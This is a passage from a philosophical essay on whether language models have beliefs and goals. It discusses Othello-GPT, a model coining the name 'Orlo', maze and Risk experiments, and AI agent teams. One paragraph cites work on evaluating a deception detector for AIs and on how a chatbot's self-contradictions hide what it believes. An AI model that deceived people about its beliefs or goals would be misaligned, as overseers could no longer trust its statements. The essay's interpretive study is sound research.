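In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models like ChatGPT have internal states that represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is strong. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. A second program used the model's internal activity to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence that models' outputs depend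 on such internal states, because a state can carry information without representing anything, as smoke carries information about fire.

They are undecided about whether models have dispositions to act. They say the crucial question is whether what a model writes is stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find the way models play games suggestive but not decisive.

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the view that a language model only passes on what people have written. The name "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to the poet because an author once used it to refer to him. Even a new sentence can get its meaning from earlier writers in this way. A program that swaps the names in a biography might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. This view resembles the summative view of groups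 because it traces whatever the system seems to think to individual people.

New names are harder to explain. Suppose a user asks a language model to make a pattern out of keyboard characters, and the model names the pattern "Orlo". Nobody had used that name for that pattern before, so the model can't have copied the reference from its training text. Its use of the name is easy to explain if it intended to name the pattern. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if interpretationism is true, such cases are evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They add that models could have these without being conscious or intelligent.

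The naming is weaker evidence by the stricter standard of added predictive power. If the model intended "Orlo" as a name, we can predict that it will keep using it for the same pattern, but we could predict that equally well from models' tendency to reuse names from earlier in a conversation.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue in the opposite direction. If someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, only her intention settles whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. They think that all words need intentions behind them in some such way, and that language models have none, so what the models write has no meaning. They give several reasons for denying that models have intentions:

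- A model breaks text into fragments that are common, not fragments that have meanings, and it gives "bat" the same code in both senses.
- Its developers train it to predict the next fragment, not to say what is true.
- It chooses fragments partly at random, so it can answer the same question inconsistently on different occasions.

The point about codes looks weak. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that the model starts with a fixed code for each fragment, then repeatedly updates it with information from the surrounding text, so "bat" can have different internal states in different sentences. In any case, a strict interpretationist would say that neither the codes nor the training matters if the behaviour is right.

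An interpretationist can't dismiss the inconsistent answers so easily. If a model answers "yes" to some question in nine conversations out of ten, any two conversations have an 18 per cent chance of contradicting each other. Yet the hypothesis that the model believes the answer is "yes" still makes the ten answers 40 times as likely as a coin flip would, as with the delivery robot. However, a forecaster who expected the model to repeat the most common answer in its training text might do just as well. A better test would be to tell the model, for example, that a bridge has closed, and see whether its advice about bus routes, delivery times and house prices changes to match.

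Conversation alone is also poor evidence because we are often unsure of a language model's goals as well as its beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can be fairly sure what animals want. If we know that a dog wants food, what it does about an unattended plate is evidence of its beliefs. A chatbot does little except talk, so when it contradicts itself, there may be no action to show which statement it believes. Companies are easier to interpret because we can usually assume that they want profits, and we can compare what they say with what they do. Brown and Williamson's efforts to hide research were better evidence of what it believed than its denials were.

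### Keys that open nothing

Models that act give us more evidence. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move one square at a time through mazes towards a goal. They rotated and reflected the mazes and swapped the start with the finish, but none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how well the model did. If it had simply tended to move in certain directions, at least some of the changes should have affected its performance.

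The model behaved less consistently when the maze contained a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and got through every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of them through the key, it collected the key 67 per cent of the time. It also reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same mazes without a key.

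Someone who ascribed only the official goal to the model would have predicted most of its moves, but not its detours for keys. A belief that keys are useful could explain the detours, and the model could sensibly have picked it up from human writing about games. But a mere attraction to keys would lead to the same detours. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could tell the model that the maze has no doors. The detours should then stop if they came from a belief that keys are useful for opening doors, but might continue if they came from an attraction.

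Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model and recovered a rough map of the maze, including the model's position and the goal. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. This helps to separate bad reasoning from bad information, because a wrong turn may make sense if the map is wrong. The same distinction mattered on the Vincennes.

The experiment is better evidence about goals than about beliefs, because the model could always see the whole maze. Arghal and colleagues chose fully visible mazes partly because language models, including leading ones, did badly when they could see only part of a maze, and often went back over the same ground. But a stable false belief would be easiest to notice in a partly hidden maze. A model that wrongly thought the exit was in the north should keep heading north until it saw evidence against this.

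A model's written statements about its own goals can also mislead. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 written plans by models playing the board game Risk. Google's Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5 per cent of its plans, compared with 3.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude and 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Gemini mentioned it more often as it came closer to winning, and in every plan once it held 20 or more territories.

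Gemini wrote most of the statements about the goal, which may show that it focused more on the goal than the other models did. But a chess player who never writes "I want to checkmate the king" may want to just as much. Across all the models, players gained an average of about 5.2 territories in turns when they stated the goal and about 4.1 in other turns. This difference doesn't show that stating the goal helped, because most of the statements were Gemini's, and it wrote more of them when it was already ahead.

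### Teams of AI agents

Developers also combine AI agents into teams, where one agent might draw up a plan while others carry it out and check the results. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses a definition of an agent that we can apply to a whole team. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its decisions affect the world differently. Suppose a team of agents orders stock for a warehouse, and the supplier starts sending two boxes for every one ordered. If the team notices and halves its orders, it passes the test, whichever agent noticed. List remarks that research on such systems has mostly examined how the agents interact and paid less attention to whether the whole becomes an agent.

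Backes's objection applies to an AI team as it does to Ford if the team's members have beliefs. Everyone agrees that Ford's executives do, but we can't assume that language models do. If they don't, the team contains no believers whose behaviour we could really be predicting. Then either the team has beliefs that its members lack, or nothing in the warehouse believes anything and the team's beliefs are a convenient fiction.

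A team can be more predictable than its members, so an interpretationist who applies the same test to both might find that the members' answers are too erratic to count as beliefs but the team's are not. Suppose five agents each have an independent 80 per cent chance of giving the answer that the evidence supports, and the team goes with the majority. The team will then give that answer 94 per cent of the time. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, each agent scores 0.19 per question, like the mouse, and the team scores 0.47.

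The result depends on the agents making different mistakes. Five copies of one model may well go wrong on the same questions, and if they always do, the vote is no more accurate than a single copy. It is also unclear whether five copies with different instructions count as five members or one. If only the underlying model could have beliefs, the team looks more like a single agent in several roles than a committee.

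The two mice suggest another reason to predict the team instead of its members. If they are competing, we have to follow each one's guesses about the other. If they are cooperating, and both benefit whichever finds the cheese, we can treat the pair as a single system that wants the cheese found. We may not know which mouse will turn left, but we can predict that they won't both search the same corner for long. This takes much less effort than modelling each mouse's view of the other. Treating the pair as one system works only if the members share a goal, which is why treating the company as one agent may have suited Upjohn better than British Steel.

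Backes's redundancy objection therefore remains a testable claim. It would be right about a particular team if forecasters who interpreted the members predicted the team's behaviour at least as well, for the same effort, as forecasters who interpreted the team as a whole. AI teams suit this test because researchers can do things with them that they can't do with Ford: rerun them from the same starting point, read every message and change one member at a time.

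Suppose the warehouse team orders too early because it has wrongly concluded that its supplier is unreliable. Researchers could also replace all the agents at once with a different company's model, keeping the roles and the shared records, and see whether the early orders continue. If they stop, the mistake probably belonged to the old members. If they continue, researchers can still predict them by assuming that the team thinks its supplier is unreliable, even though none of the original members remain. Backes could reply that the new agents read the records and came to believe them, as newly hired managers do, but he would have to grant that language models can believe what they read.
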